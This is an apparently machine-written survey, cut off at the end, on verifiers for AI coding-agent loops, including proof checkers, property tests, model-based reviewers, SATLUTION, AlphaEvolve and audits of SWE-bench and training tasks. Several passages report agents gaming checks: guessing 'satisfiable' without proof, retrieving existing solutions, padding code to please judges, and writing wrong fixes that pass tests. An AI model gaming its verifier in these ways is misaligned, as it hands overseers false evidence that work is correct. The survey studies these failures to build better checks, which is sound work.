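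A sorting routine can make its output easy to check by reporting where each number stood in the input. The checker confirms that the routine used every input position exactly once, that the numbers match and that the output is in order. This takes one pass through the list and proves the output correct, regardless of how the routine works or who wrote it. The engineer has to trust only the checker, the specification behind it and the machine it runs on.

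The result applies only to the list that was checked, so the engineer must either run the checker on every output in daily use or accept that she has tested only a sample. She also needs a program that produces certificates. This approach works best when answers are hard to find but easy to confirm, as with timetables that satisfy many constraints or the solutions returned by SAT solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true. It works less well for claims that an answer is the best possible. A checker can easily confirm the length of a delivery route through 200 towns, but confirming that no shorter route exists is usually much harder.

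### Comparison with an existing program

When a program already does the job, the verifier can run it and the candidate on the same inputs and compare the results. The existing program, known as the reference implementation, then serves as the specification. This suits optimisation, tidying and translation, where the new code should behave exactly like the old.

*Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes R2E, a system that builds such comparisons for ordinary software repositories. A language model receives information about the surrounding code and writes a test harness that runs a candidate function against the original inside its own repository. The function can therefore use its usual files and libraries, and nobody has to write a general description of what it should do. An agent that rewrites part of its own scaffold, such as a file-search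 tool, could use the same method to check that the tool still returns the same results.

Jain also used comparison to translate Zopfli, Google's compression library, from C to Rust. The system recorded values from runs of the whole program and used them to test each translated function separately. The finished translation of 3,000 lines of C was then validated against the original on 1,000,000 inputs. A test on this scale is strong evidence that the translation behaves like the original, but only for inputs like those tested.

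The engineer must trust the reference, the choice of inputs and the rule for comparing outputs. If the existing sorting routine drops repeated numbers, a candidate with the same fault passes and a correct one fails. A verifier that requires identical output can also reject a correct candidate when a task has several right answers. For example, if the old routine sorts customer records by surname and keeps two people called Smith in their original order, the verifier will reject a new version that swaps them, even if their order doesn't matter. Here it would be better to check only the properties that matter.

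### Randomised property tests

A property test generates many inputs, runs the candidate on each one, and checks general conditions on the output. For sorting, a few lines of code can produce random lists and apply Ordered and SameItems, and the test takes seconds.

Passing the tests gives statistical evidence that the routine is correct. If the routine fails on a fraction $p$ of the lists the generator produces, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.3\%$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this probability is about 5%. After 1,000 passes, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the routine fails on fewer than 0.3% of such lists.

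Whether the test catches the fault depends heavily on how the lists are generated. Suppose the generator makes lists of ten numbers, each drawn from one to a billion. The chance that any of 1,000 lists contains a repeat is about 1 in 22,000, so a routine that drops repeats will almost certainly pass. If the generator draws from one to ten instead, 99.96% of lists contain a repeat, and the first test will probably catch the fault.

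A formal proof of the same two conditions would rule out the fault for every list. But the property test has the advantage of running the actual program on an actual machine. For example, a routine might compare two numbers by subtracting one from the other. This is correct for the unlimited integers that Dafny normally uses, but with 32-bit integers the subtraction can overflow and give the wrong sign. A test with large enough numbers would find this problem, which a proof about unlimited integers would miss. Verus enforces fixed-size integers, which is one reason proofs in it take more work.

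Property tests suit data structures, file formats and other code with rules that hold for all inputs. For a compression program, an engineer might test that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. But some rules are hard to turn into tests. Xie and colleagues couldn't convert 15% of their output conditions, including some that range over infinitely many values. Zhao and colleagues caution that making a condition executable may weaken it.

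### Fixed unit tests

A unit test might check that the sorting routine turns $[3,1,2]$ into $[1,2,3]$. Passing shows only that the program gives the expected result on the tested inputs. A program could pass by storing the expected answers in a table, so Bursuc and colleagues withheld unit tests from their models and used them only as an extra check on finished programs.

Unit tests remain useful because people often find it easier to give an example than to state a rule. A developer may know which error message should appear when a file is missing without having a formal specification for the whole program. Most established repositories also have tests already, so a loop can run them with little extra effort.

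For training, the Qwen team at Alibaba collects tests from human developers' repairs to real software. As *The Verification Horizon* explains, a set of tests must fail before the repair and pass after it. This confirms that the tests detect the original problem, but not that they match the agent's instructions. The team found some tests that checked a different feature from the one described and others that required the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake. The engineer therefore has to trust the choice of examples and the expected answers. If the agent can see the tests, she also has to consider whether it wrote the code to fit them.

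### Model-based reviewers

Some requirements are hard to express as rules or examples. For these, a language model can read the task and the candidate code and decide whether the code passes, perhaps using a checklist. A pass means only that the model found no serious fault, so the engineer has to trust the model's judgement, the instructions it was given and its independence from the agent that wrote the code.

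Reviewers can also use the software they judge. The Qwen team built one for web pages that plans a series of clicks and keystrokes, has a browser carry them out, and judges recordings of the results. For whole repositories, the team used an agent that lists the requirements and checks the code against them. This reviewer chose among up to four versions of each project, and the team compared its choice with the results of the project's original tests. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, chose the version with the highest test score 70.4% of the time.

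According to the team, some reviewers went wrong by reading the code without running anything. Others repaired bugs before assessing the code, or explained away tests that the program had failed. More detailed instructions raised one model's success rate from 57.9% to 67.4%, but an even longer set of rules lowered it to 59.6%.

A review can take anything from a single model call to a full agent run for each candidate. That effort is easiest to justify for qualities that the other verifiers miss. In the sorting example, a reviewer could notice that a correct routine is needlessly slow or hard to read. Zhao and colleagues used a model to check whether programs with accepted proofs used the algorithm the task asked for. In Dafny, Gemini-3 Flash obtained a passing proof on 55.8% of tasks, but only 40.3% also passed the review.

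### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

*The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026, proposes three criteria for judging verifiers. Scalability is whether a verifier can produce verdicts with few enough resources to be practical for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intention the verdict reflects. Robustness is whether the verdict stays faithful across varied and adversarial inputs, and as a stronger agent optimises against it.

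The team claims that most existing approaches meet only two of the three criteria of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. It describes unit tests as scalable and relatively robust but says they capture little of the intention. It considers model-based judges scalable and faithful but exploitable, and expert review faithful and robust but too expensive to scale.

Before researchers added a monitor, 28.6% of a Qwen model's attempts on three software benchmarks passed the tests while taking a suspicious shortcut, such as retrieving an existing solution. Another 40.2% passed without one, so about two in five passes were suspect. Some of the suspect patches may have worked, but they were poor evidence that the agent could solve the problem. After training with a monitor that examined the agent's actions and penalised shortcuts, the share of attempts that passed with a shortcut fell to 0.6%.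 Much of the robustness against shortcuts therefore came from the monitor.

Model-based judges can also be less faithful than their rating suggests. The Qwen team's checklist-based judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But when comparing two web pages, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. This agreement rate matters more for an improvement loop, which has to judge individual candidates. Models trained against judges that did not interact with the page also learned to raise their scores by writing longer code, which did not happen with the reviewer that used a browser.

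Expert review can also miss errors. Experts had already reviewed the 60 VeriContest specifications that were later found to be incomplete. Ye and colleagues let agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, and these proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed.

The Qwen team built and tested four kinds of verifier, none of them a proof checker. The team argues that a perfect verifier is unrealistic, citing Rice's theorem. Under the theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. A proof checker partly avoids this limit by requiring the agent to supply a proof and rejecting any program without one, so it rejects some correct programs.

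A proof checker comes close to meeting all three criteria for the sorting routine. Two short conditions capture everything the engineer wants except speed, checking takes little compute, and a properly configured checker is very hard to fool. The same checker would score badly on faithfulness for the clearer settings page, which has no full specification. The claim that verifiers meet only two criteria is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for open-ended work, but the ratings depend on the task as much as on the kind of verifier.

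The engineer can also combine kinds of verifier. Jain tested two ways of choosing among 26 proposed patches for each problem in SWE-bench Verified. One ran newly written tests and chose a correct patch for 43.7% of problems, while the other used a model to score the agent's work without running it and reached 42.8%. Together they reached 51.0%, which suggests that they made different mistakes. For sorting, she could sensibly run the property test on every candidate, since it takes seconds and returns the lists that fail, and ask for a proof only of the version she intends to keep.

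## Combining a correctness check with a measured goal

A property test or a proof can show the engineer that her new sorting routine is correct, but she also wanted it to be faster, and neither of them measures speed. Loops with both aims usually let the verifier decide which candidates are eligible and then rank the eligible ones by a measurement. If $V$ is the verifier and $T(c)$ is the measured running time of candidate $c$, the loop looks for

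$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c\,:\,V(c)=1} T(c),$$

which is the fastest candidate among those that pass. A candidate that fails never enters the comparison, however fast it is.

*AutoKernel* (2026) describes a system that speeds up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics processor. The system rejects any candidate that fails one of five correctness stages, and it measures speed only for candidates that pass them all. This order also saves money whenever timing a candidate costs more than checking it.

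### Why the two should stay separate

The engineer could instead add the two results together, scoring each routine as 0.7 times the share of test lists it sorts correctly plus 0.3 times the share of running time it saves. The incumbent sorts every list correctly and saves no time, so it scores 0.70. A correct candidate that saves 20% of the time scores 0.76. A routine that drops repeated numbers fails on the one list in ten that contains repeats, but if it saves half the time it scores 0.78, so the loop would keep it over the correct candidate.

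A heavier weight on correctness makes this rarer but doesn't prevent it. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, that routine loses. But a fault that affects one list in a thousand lowers the score by only 0.0009, so a change that introduces the fault and saves more than 0.9% of the time still raises the score. Any such formula lets time savings make up for some wrong answers, and over hundreds of iterations an agent may well find faults that raise its score.

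Weights do less harm when they combine only measured goals. If the engineer cares about both speed and memory, she has to decide how much extra memory she would accept to save a second, but a poor choice still leaves her with a correct program.

Partial credit can still help early in a search, when every candidate may fail and a plain rejection doesn't show which one came closest. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for customers who use AlphaEvolve, therefore recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four tests out of five, and soft penalties even for hard constraints. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes a design in which only correct programs reach the performance tests, but the search still maximises one combined score. That is safe only if every correct program scores higher than every incorrect one.

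An engineer can use partial credit to help choose which programs the agent edits next, while still requiring a strict pass before a program replaces the current one. The Darwin Gödel Machine made a similar separation by keeping weak versions in its archive so that later versions could be built from them.

### Checking the answers of a SAT solver

The most detailed example of this design comes from satisfiability solving, usually shortened to SAT. A SAT problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the solver has to say whether any choice of values makes the whole formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one true part. Take these three:

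- $a$ or $b$
- $a$ or not $b$
- not $a$ or $b$

Setting both variables to true satisfies all three. A solver that reports "satisfiable" can return those values, and a checker confirms the result by substituting them into the formula.

With a fourth clause, "not $a$ or not $b$", no choice of values works, so the correct answer is "unsatisfiable" and the solver has no values to return. A checker could try all four combinations here, but a formula with 300 variables has about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so the solver has to supply a proof. In this example, the first two clauses imply $a$ and the last two imply not $a$, which is a contradiction.

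Solvers commonly write such proofs in the DRAT format. A DRAT proof adds clauses to the formula one at a time, and the checker confirms that no addition makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The last addition is an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy, so the original formula must have been unsatisfiable too.

Both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers come with a certificate. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* rules require every main-track solver to write proofs of unsatisfiability, and the organisers provide formally verified programs to check them.

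However, proofs can take a lot of computation. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) entered a version of its parallel solver Mallob that checks proofs while it runs. This version performed much worse than the ordinary one, but it also used a different underlying solver, so proof checking may not explain the whole gap.

The competition ranks solvers by their PAR-2 score, an average running time with a penalty for unsolved problems. With a time limit of $L$ and $n$ problems, it is

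$$\text{PAR-2} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad p_i = \begin{cases} t_i & \text{if the solver finishes problem } i \text{ in time } t_i \le L \\ 2L & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The score is the average time per problem in seconds, and lower is better. An unsolved problem counts as 10,000 seconds, twice the 5,000-second limit. A solver that finishes three problems in 100 seconds each and misses a fourth scores 2,575. A solver that takes 2,000 seconds on each of the four scores 2,000 and ranks higher, even though it takes twenty times as long on the problems both solve.

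### SATLUTION

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, an NVIDIA system that applies the design to whole SAT solvers. It started from five solvers entered in the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned a change and another wrote it, working across a repository of tens of thousands of lines. The system then checked the new solver and, if it passed, timed it on the 2024 competition's 400 problems.

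The verifier has two stages. The first compiles the solver and runs it on 115 very easy formulas. A compile error, crash or wrong answer ends the cycle, and the agent receives the details. The second stage uses a larger set of past competition problems whose answers are known. It checks every "satisfiable" answer by substituting the solver's values into the formula, and every "unsatisfiable" answer by passing the solver's proof to an external DRAT checker. The solver's speed can count toward the reward only if the solver passes both stages.

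In early experiments, Yu and colleagues checked answers only at the end of a full benchmark run. A simple programming mistake wasted at least an hour and a half, and faulty solvers distorted the feedback that guided the next change. The two-stage verifier caught most such mistakes before the full run began.

The agents also worked under written rules, which banned optimisations for particular problems and required a proof for every answer of "unsatisfiable". Without these rules, agents tried shortcuts such as stopping early and guessing that a formula was satisfiable. In a preliminary run of 20 cycles without them, 7 cycles failed and 8 produced much slower solvers.

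In the main run of 70 cycles, 11 variants crashed on some of the 400 competition problems, 4 failed validation of their answers or proofs, and 9 were correct but much slower. The system removed all 24. A correctness check alone would have kept the 9 slow variants, and a speed measurement alone might have rewarded some of the wrong ones. The crashes also suggest that 115 easy formulas are a fairly coarse filter. Yu and colleagues report that no solver that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition problems.

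By about cycle 50, SATLUTION's solver was beating the 2025 competition winner on the 2024 problems. It had trained on those problems, so the more important test was the 2025 problems, which were not used in the search.

| Solver | 2025 problems solved, on the researchers' hardware | Official competition count |
|---|---|---|
| Best SATLUTION solver | 347 | – |
| Second SATLUTION solver | 345 | – |
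| Third SATLUTION solver | 344 | – |
| Competition winner | 334 | 327 |
| Competition runner-up | 331 | 321 |

Yu and colleagues ran all the solvers themselves, on their own hardware and under the same conditions, so the lead of 13 problems is a fair comparison. The change of hardware alone let the winner solve 7 more problems, so comparing SATLUTION's 347 with the winner's official 327 would overstate the lead. If the researchers picked their three solvers by their 2025 results, that would also favour SATLUTION slightly, but even the third solved ten more problems than the winner.

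The choice of measurement affected which problems the agent worked on. While the main feedback was the number of problems solved, the solvers improved mostly on unsatisfiable formulas. After PAR-2 scores were added, the agent worked on solving medium and hard satisfiable formulas faster. Yu and colleagues had withheld these scores for the first 33 cycles because they feared the agent would find odd optimisations aimed at the competition's scoring formula. The verifier could not rank these solvers, since all of them could be correct.

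SATLUTION was less autonomous than the paper's title implies. Researchers wrote the verifier and the timing system by hand before the search began. The agents often struggled on their own, and people had to step in to deal with wrong answers and memory errors. People also chose the broader strategy in later stages. The researchers estimate that the project cost less than \$20,000, excluding their own labour, with most of the money going to computing time rather than the models.

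No independent replication seems to have appeared. The nearest later work is *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), which generated more than 5,700 SAT solvers, ran them more than 1.8 million times, and compared them with the winners of the last four competitions. It warns that agents working at this scale can score well without faithfully doing the task.

SATLUTION also started with solvers from a competition that requires proofs, an advantage that a new solver would lack. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), an agent wrote an SMT solver from scratch, and the hardest part was producing proofs that Lean would accept. This required a lot of human guidance and still failed on a number of problems.

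### AlphaEvolve

In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user writes one function that both checks and measures a candidate, returning one or more scores to maximise. If the goal is to find a large graph with some property, for example, the function runs the candidate program to build a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. The user has to make sure that a graph without the property cannot score well.

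Specifying a score and constraints that lead to valid solutions can take a lot of work. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), written for mathematicians, cautions that correctness is inseparable from how the user specifies the score. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that steered AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

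Google's engineers sometimes avoided the problem by restricting what the agent could change. In data-centre scheduling, AlphaEvolve wrote only the formula for ranking machines, and the scheduler applied it only to machines it had already confirmed could run the job. A bad formula could waste capacity but not send a job to an unsuitable machine. Novikov and colleagues call this correctness by construction.

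| Target | What ensures correctness | What the search measures | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | The agent only ranks machines that can already run the job | Simulated use of past workloads | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Matrix multiplication kernel | The agent changes only how the kernel divides up the work | Running time | 23% faster on average |
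| FlashAttention, a routine used in language models | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then confirmation by experts for all inputs | Running time | 32% faster |

The newest well-documented result, from August 2026, is a lower upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication, $\omega$. The fastest possible method for multiplying two large $n \times n$ matrices takes roughly $n^{\omega}$ operations, but nobody knows the exact value of $\omega$. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best proven upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60% of that improvement came from an optimisation method the researchers designed themselves, and the rest came from AlphaEvolve's changes to the method.

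An earlier theorem shows that any set of numbers satisfying certain constraints proves an upper bound on $\omega$. The constraints serve as the correctness check, and the goal of the search is to make the bound as low as possible. Each candidate was a program that ran for about five hours on one GPU and returned a bound. The runs used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, in which a rounding error can make a violated constraint look satisfied.

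For the final claim, Dupont and colleagues therefore rounded the search's best solution to exact fractions and recomputed every quantity, rather than relying on the search's own figure. They replaced each logarithm with a fraction that erred on the safe side. With this check, a numerical error in the search could waste five hours but not produce a false bound.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports 30% fewer errors in detecting DNA variants and a 20% cut in the excess data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. It also reports that a model for planning electricity grids now finds feasible solutions over 88% of the time, up from 14%. These are the company's own figures, and the review doesn't explain how the teams checked correctness. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and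 Tamulevičius, 2026) announced that any Google Cloud customer could use the system from July 2026. Many more people will therefore be writing their own evaluators.

### Noise and tuning in the measurement

A deterministic routine gives the same result each time the engineer runs the property test on the same lists, but its measured running time varies because the machine is also doing other things. This variation matters more in a search than in a single comparison, because the search selects the candidates that looked fastest.

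Suppose timing errors have a standard deviation of 2% and the agent proposes 100 correct candidates, none of them faster than the incumbent. The luckiest will look about 5% faster on average, and the loop will adopt it. Averaging 25 timings for each candidate reduces the error to 0.4%, and the luckiest then looks only about 1% faster. It takes fewer runs to time each candidate a few times and then time the apparent winner again. Only the new runs should be used to estimate its gain, because the earlier runs helped to select it and are biased in its favor.

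A time limit can make the noise worse. Under PAR-2 with a 5,000-second limit, a solver that finishes a problem in 4,990 seconds scores 4,990, while one that needs 5,010 scores 10,000. With 400 problems, that 20-second difference on one problem changes the average by about 12.5 seconds. Small differences between two solvers' PAR-2 scores may come from a few problems near the limit.

The measuring conditions also have to be the same for every candidate. SATLUTION timed its solvers on a cluster of 800 machines that all had the same model of processor. Meta's system for writing GPU kernels, described in *KernelEvolve* (2025), keeps the measuring code separate from the code the model writes and uses the same measuring code for every variant.

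Repeating the timing doesn't help if the inputs are unrepresentative. If the engineer times the routine on lists that are already nearly in order, the agent may switch to insertion sort, which moves each number back to its place one step at a time. This is very fast on such lists but very slow on long shuffled ones. The routine still sorts every list correctly, so it will pass any correctness check, and timing it again on the same lists will only show the same gain.

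She can reduce this risk by timing a wide range of inputs. *AutoKernel* measures matrix multiplication on sizes from very small to very large, including long, narrow matrices. She also needs inputs that the search has never used. For the matrix multiplication kernel, Novikov and colleagues collected input shapes from real users, used half in the search and tested the result on the other half.

*Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) describes agents that proposed new settings for the solver cvc5. A fixed program measured each proposal and checked the solutions that the solver returned. On problems withheld from the tuning, the new settings beat the official version in 10 of 13 competition divisions in 2026 and in 8 in 2025. The average gains across divisions were 7.8% in 2026 and 6.8% in 2025.

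Users sometimes want code tuned to particular inputs. Insertion sort, for example, is a good choice for a company that only sorts nearly ordered lists. Even then, the final timing needs new lists of the same kind, which may be scarce. The families of SAT problems in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* range from 2 to 9,842 formulas, and a family of two leaves almost nothing to withhold for a final test. The engineer can collect more lists from daily use, but she should set some aside for the final comparison, because lists used to choose between candidates are no longer new.

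## Measuring how often the verifier is wrong

If the verifier passes a routine that loses repeated numbers, the loop will time it and may well keep it because it is fast. Before relying on the verdicts, the engineer needs to know the verifier's false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that pass, and its false rejection rate, which is the share of correct candidates that fail. To estimate these rates, she needs candidates whose correctness she knows from a source other than the verifier.

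### Testing the verifier on known candidates

*Veritas* describes a way to build such a collection, and the method works well for sorting. The engineer starts with a reference solution, which must pass, and a candidate that does nothing, which must fail. She adds correct candidates that differ from the reference, such as another sorting algorithm, because an overly strict verifier may accept only the solution its author had in mind. Then she breaks the reference in small ways, such as by changing one comparison or deleting one line, a technique called mutation testing. Each broken version that passes points to something the verifier doesn't check.

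The earlier property test uses 1,000 random lists of ten numbers. The table shows its verdicts on seven candidates for both ways of drawing the numbers.

| Candidate | Correct? | Numbers from one to a billion | Numbers from one to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge sort (the reference) | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Insertion sort | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Returns the list unchanged | No | Fail | Fail |
| Returns an empty list | No | Fail | Fail |
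| Loses repeated numbers | No | Pass, almost always | Fail |
| Crashes on an empty list | No | Pass | Pass |
| Compares numbers by 32-bit subtraction | No | Pass | Pass |

The routine that crashes passes the tests because every test list has ten numbers, and the one that subtracts passes because no two test numbers are far enough apart for their difference to overflow. She can catch all the faults in the table by drawing lists of many lengths, including zero, and mixing small numbers with the largest and smallest 32-bit integers.

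The collection of candidates also needs testing, so *Veritas* deletes one check at a time from the verifier and confirms that some candidate exposes the deletion. In the table, the routines that return an empty list or an unchanged one expose the deletion of the two sorting conditions.

A person has to check the surprising verdicts, because a mutation doesn't always break the program. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 mutated solutions, but *Veritas* reports that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement of the task. The tests therefore accepted 10 of roughly 99 wrong solutions, a false acceptance rate of about 10%. Counting every mutated solution as wrong would have put the rate at 33%.

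The number of wrong candidates matters as well. If the engineer tries 50 and the verifier rejects them all, its true false acceptance rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. To claim a rate below 2%, she needs to try about 150 wrong candidates and have the verifier reject every one. Even then, the claim covers only candidates like the ones she tried, and an agent's mistakes may look different from a correct routine with one line missing. She should therefore add some of the agent's own past attempts, once somebody has worked out which were right.

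### How many accepted candidates are right

Suppose the tests show that the verifier accepts 95% of right candidates and 2% of wrong ones. The engineer still doesn't know what share of the accepted candidates are right, because that also depends on the agent. Let $\pi$ be the share of all candidates that are right, $a$ the share of right candidates that pass and $f$ the share of wrong candidates that pass. Then

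$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{a\pi}{a\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If one candidate in ten is right, 1,000 candidates include 100 right ones and 900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 95 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones, so 84% of the accepted candidates are right. If only one in a hundred is right, it accepts on average 9.5 right candidates and 19.8 wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted candidates are right. A verifier that is good enough for an easy task can therefore be misleading on a hard one.

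At these rates, false acceptances reduce the accuracy of the accepted set more than false rejections do. With one candidate in ten correct, halving the false acceptance rate raises the share of accepted candidates that are correct from 84% to 91%, while eliminating false rejections raises it only to 85%. False rejections also waste attempts, and they can exclude a whole class of good solutions if the verifier always rejects the same thing.

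The engineer won't usually know $\pi$, but she can estimate it from the share of candidates that pass, $A$, which the loop records anyway: $\pi = (A - f)/(a - f)$. If 5% of candidates pass, about 3.2% of all candidates are correct, as are 61% of those accepted. If $A$ falls towards 2%, nearly all accepted candidates may be wrong.

### What search does to the errors

A loop gives the verifier many chances to make a mistake. Suppose the task is beyond the agent, so that none of its candidates is right, and each has an independent 2% chance of passing. The probability that at least one of 100 gets through is

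$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

With ten tries, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 18%. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 tries, the engineer would need a false acceptance rate of about one in 2,000.

Real errors are rarely independent. If the verifier accepts every wrong answer on one task in fifty and none on the others, its average rate is also 2%, but 100 tries at each task produce a false acceptance on only 2% of tasks. But an agent that revises its code after each rejection may find a gap in the tests sooner than random attempts would, even if it isn't looking for one.

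More attempts don't solve the problem when the agent is occasionally right, either. If one candidate in a hundred is right and attempts are independent, the loop accepts a candidate after about 34 attempts on average, and that candidate has a 32% chance of being right. A larger budget makes it more likely that the loop accepts something, but doesn't change the chance that what it accepts is right.

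Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. With each model, they generated at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to check which of the passing programs were correct.

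Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, and this held across several model families. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited tries, because GPT-4o's first attempts were correct more often than the weaker models' passing programs. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts a model should make. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed the verifier a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. Problems still unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and a pass on a hard problem is more likely to be a mistake.

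The engineer can work out a similar break-even point for her own loop. If 84% of accepted candidates are right, accepting one is worthwhile on average unless a wrong candidate does more than about five times as much harm as a right one does good. If only 32% are right, that limit drops to about half as much harm. The harm from wrong sorting code in a payment system could easily exceed both limits.

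The models in this study are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and still applies. More recent work tries to plan around it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) measures a verifier's errors and uses them to choose the models, the number of candidates and the number of verifier calls together. It tests the method on software agents, partly using the results of 175 submissions to SWE-bench. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) works on certifying how often a verifier's choice is correct as the number of candidates grows.

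### Auditing accepted changes

Testing the verifier on deliberately broken routines shows which faults it misses, but not how often the agent produces those faults. For that, the engineer should have people check a random sample of accepted changes. If they find 9 wrong changes among 60, the estimated share of accepted changes that are wrong is 15%, with a plausible range of about 8% to 26%. She should also mix in some rejected changes without telling the reviewers which are which. This keeps the reviewers from trusting changes just because they passed, and it uncovers false rejections.

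OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, in which at least six engineers examined each problem. At least 59.4% of the 138 had a serious flaw. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the instructions left open. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, which made many valid solutions fail immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the problem description didn't specify.

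These are mainly false rejections, partly because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. That selection tends to favor problems with overly strict tests over problems whose tests accept wrong patches. The 59.4% therefore doesn't describe the whole benchmark, though the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of it. *Veritas* cites a separate study of false acceptances, which found that the tests for 26 of the 500 problems accepted wrong patches.

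Strict tests can also let an agent that remembers the original fix pass where a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken. Engineers working in groups of five put the figure at 34.1%, and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If the estimate is right, at least a tenth of the tasks were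 broken but still passed by a model.

The human reviewers and the agents differed most on tests that accept incomplete fixes. The humans named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Engineers who leave an audit to a model may therefore undercount false acceptances in particular.

The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole benchmark, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but OpenAI also counted tasks with tests that were too loose.

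Snowflake, a data company, looked for false acceptances in tasks that developers use to train coding agents. For each task, an agent received the correct fix and the tests, and tried to write a plausible wrong fix that would pass. It succeeded on 5,351 of the 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual validation, or about 30%. One task was to rename a class from EnumMeta to EnumType. The tests only checked that the new name existed, so adding it as a second name for the old class passed all 20 tests.

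| Audit | Tasks | Share with a problem | Main mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI | 138 that o3 often failed | At least 59.4% | False rejection |
| SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI | 731 public tasks | About 30% | Mostly false rejection |
| SWE-bench Pro, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* | The whole set | 15–24% | False rejection |
| Three training sets, Snowflake | 17,861 validated tasks | 30% | False acceptance |

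These percentages count tasks on which the tests can give a wrong result, so they are not error rates as the formula above defines them. Snowflake's agent was also trying to make the tests give wrong results, and an ordinary attempt might wrongly pass much less often.

Snowflake's training experiments suggest that the flaws still matter. Snowflake trained a model twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original loose tests and once with stronger ones. After 250 steps, the model appeared to have mastered 40.9% of the tasks with the original tests and 29.0% with the stronger ones, but part of the higher figure came from fixes that didn't work. The model trained on the stronger tests did better on held-out problems at every checkpoint.

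Audits on this scale need some automation. The Qwen team built a model-based judge that explores a task's repository and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. *The Verification Horizon* compares the judge's labels with those of human reviewers by measuring precision (the share of the judge's positive labels that the reviewers also gave) and recall (the share of the reviewers' positive labels that the judge also gave).

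| Version of the judge | Clear instructions: precision / recall | Tests match instructions: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, three votes | 97.3% / 92.2% | 74.0% / 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max, three votes | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| Qwen-Max, five votes | 97.2% / 89.6% | 72.7% / 85.1% |
| Qwen-Max, three votes, with examples | 100.0% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max, three votes, with examples and the correct patch | 100.0% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

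The judge is good at recognising clear instructions. It has more trouble with the tests, where it must work out from the code what they cover. Even when the judge could see the correct patch, about a quarter of the tasks it approved had tests that people considered mismatched. Filtering training tasks with the judge still improved results on two benchmarks and left results on a third benchmark about the same. The engineer could use such a judge to decide which of her tests a person should examine first, but its approval isn't enough to certify them.

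### When a second check helps

Running the same property test again on the same lists gives the same verdict, so it does not reduce a false acceptance rate of 2%. Two checks with that rate would both accept a wrong candidate only 0.04% of the time if their mistakes were independent.

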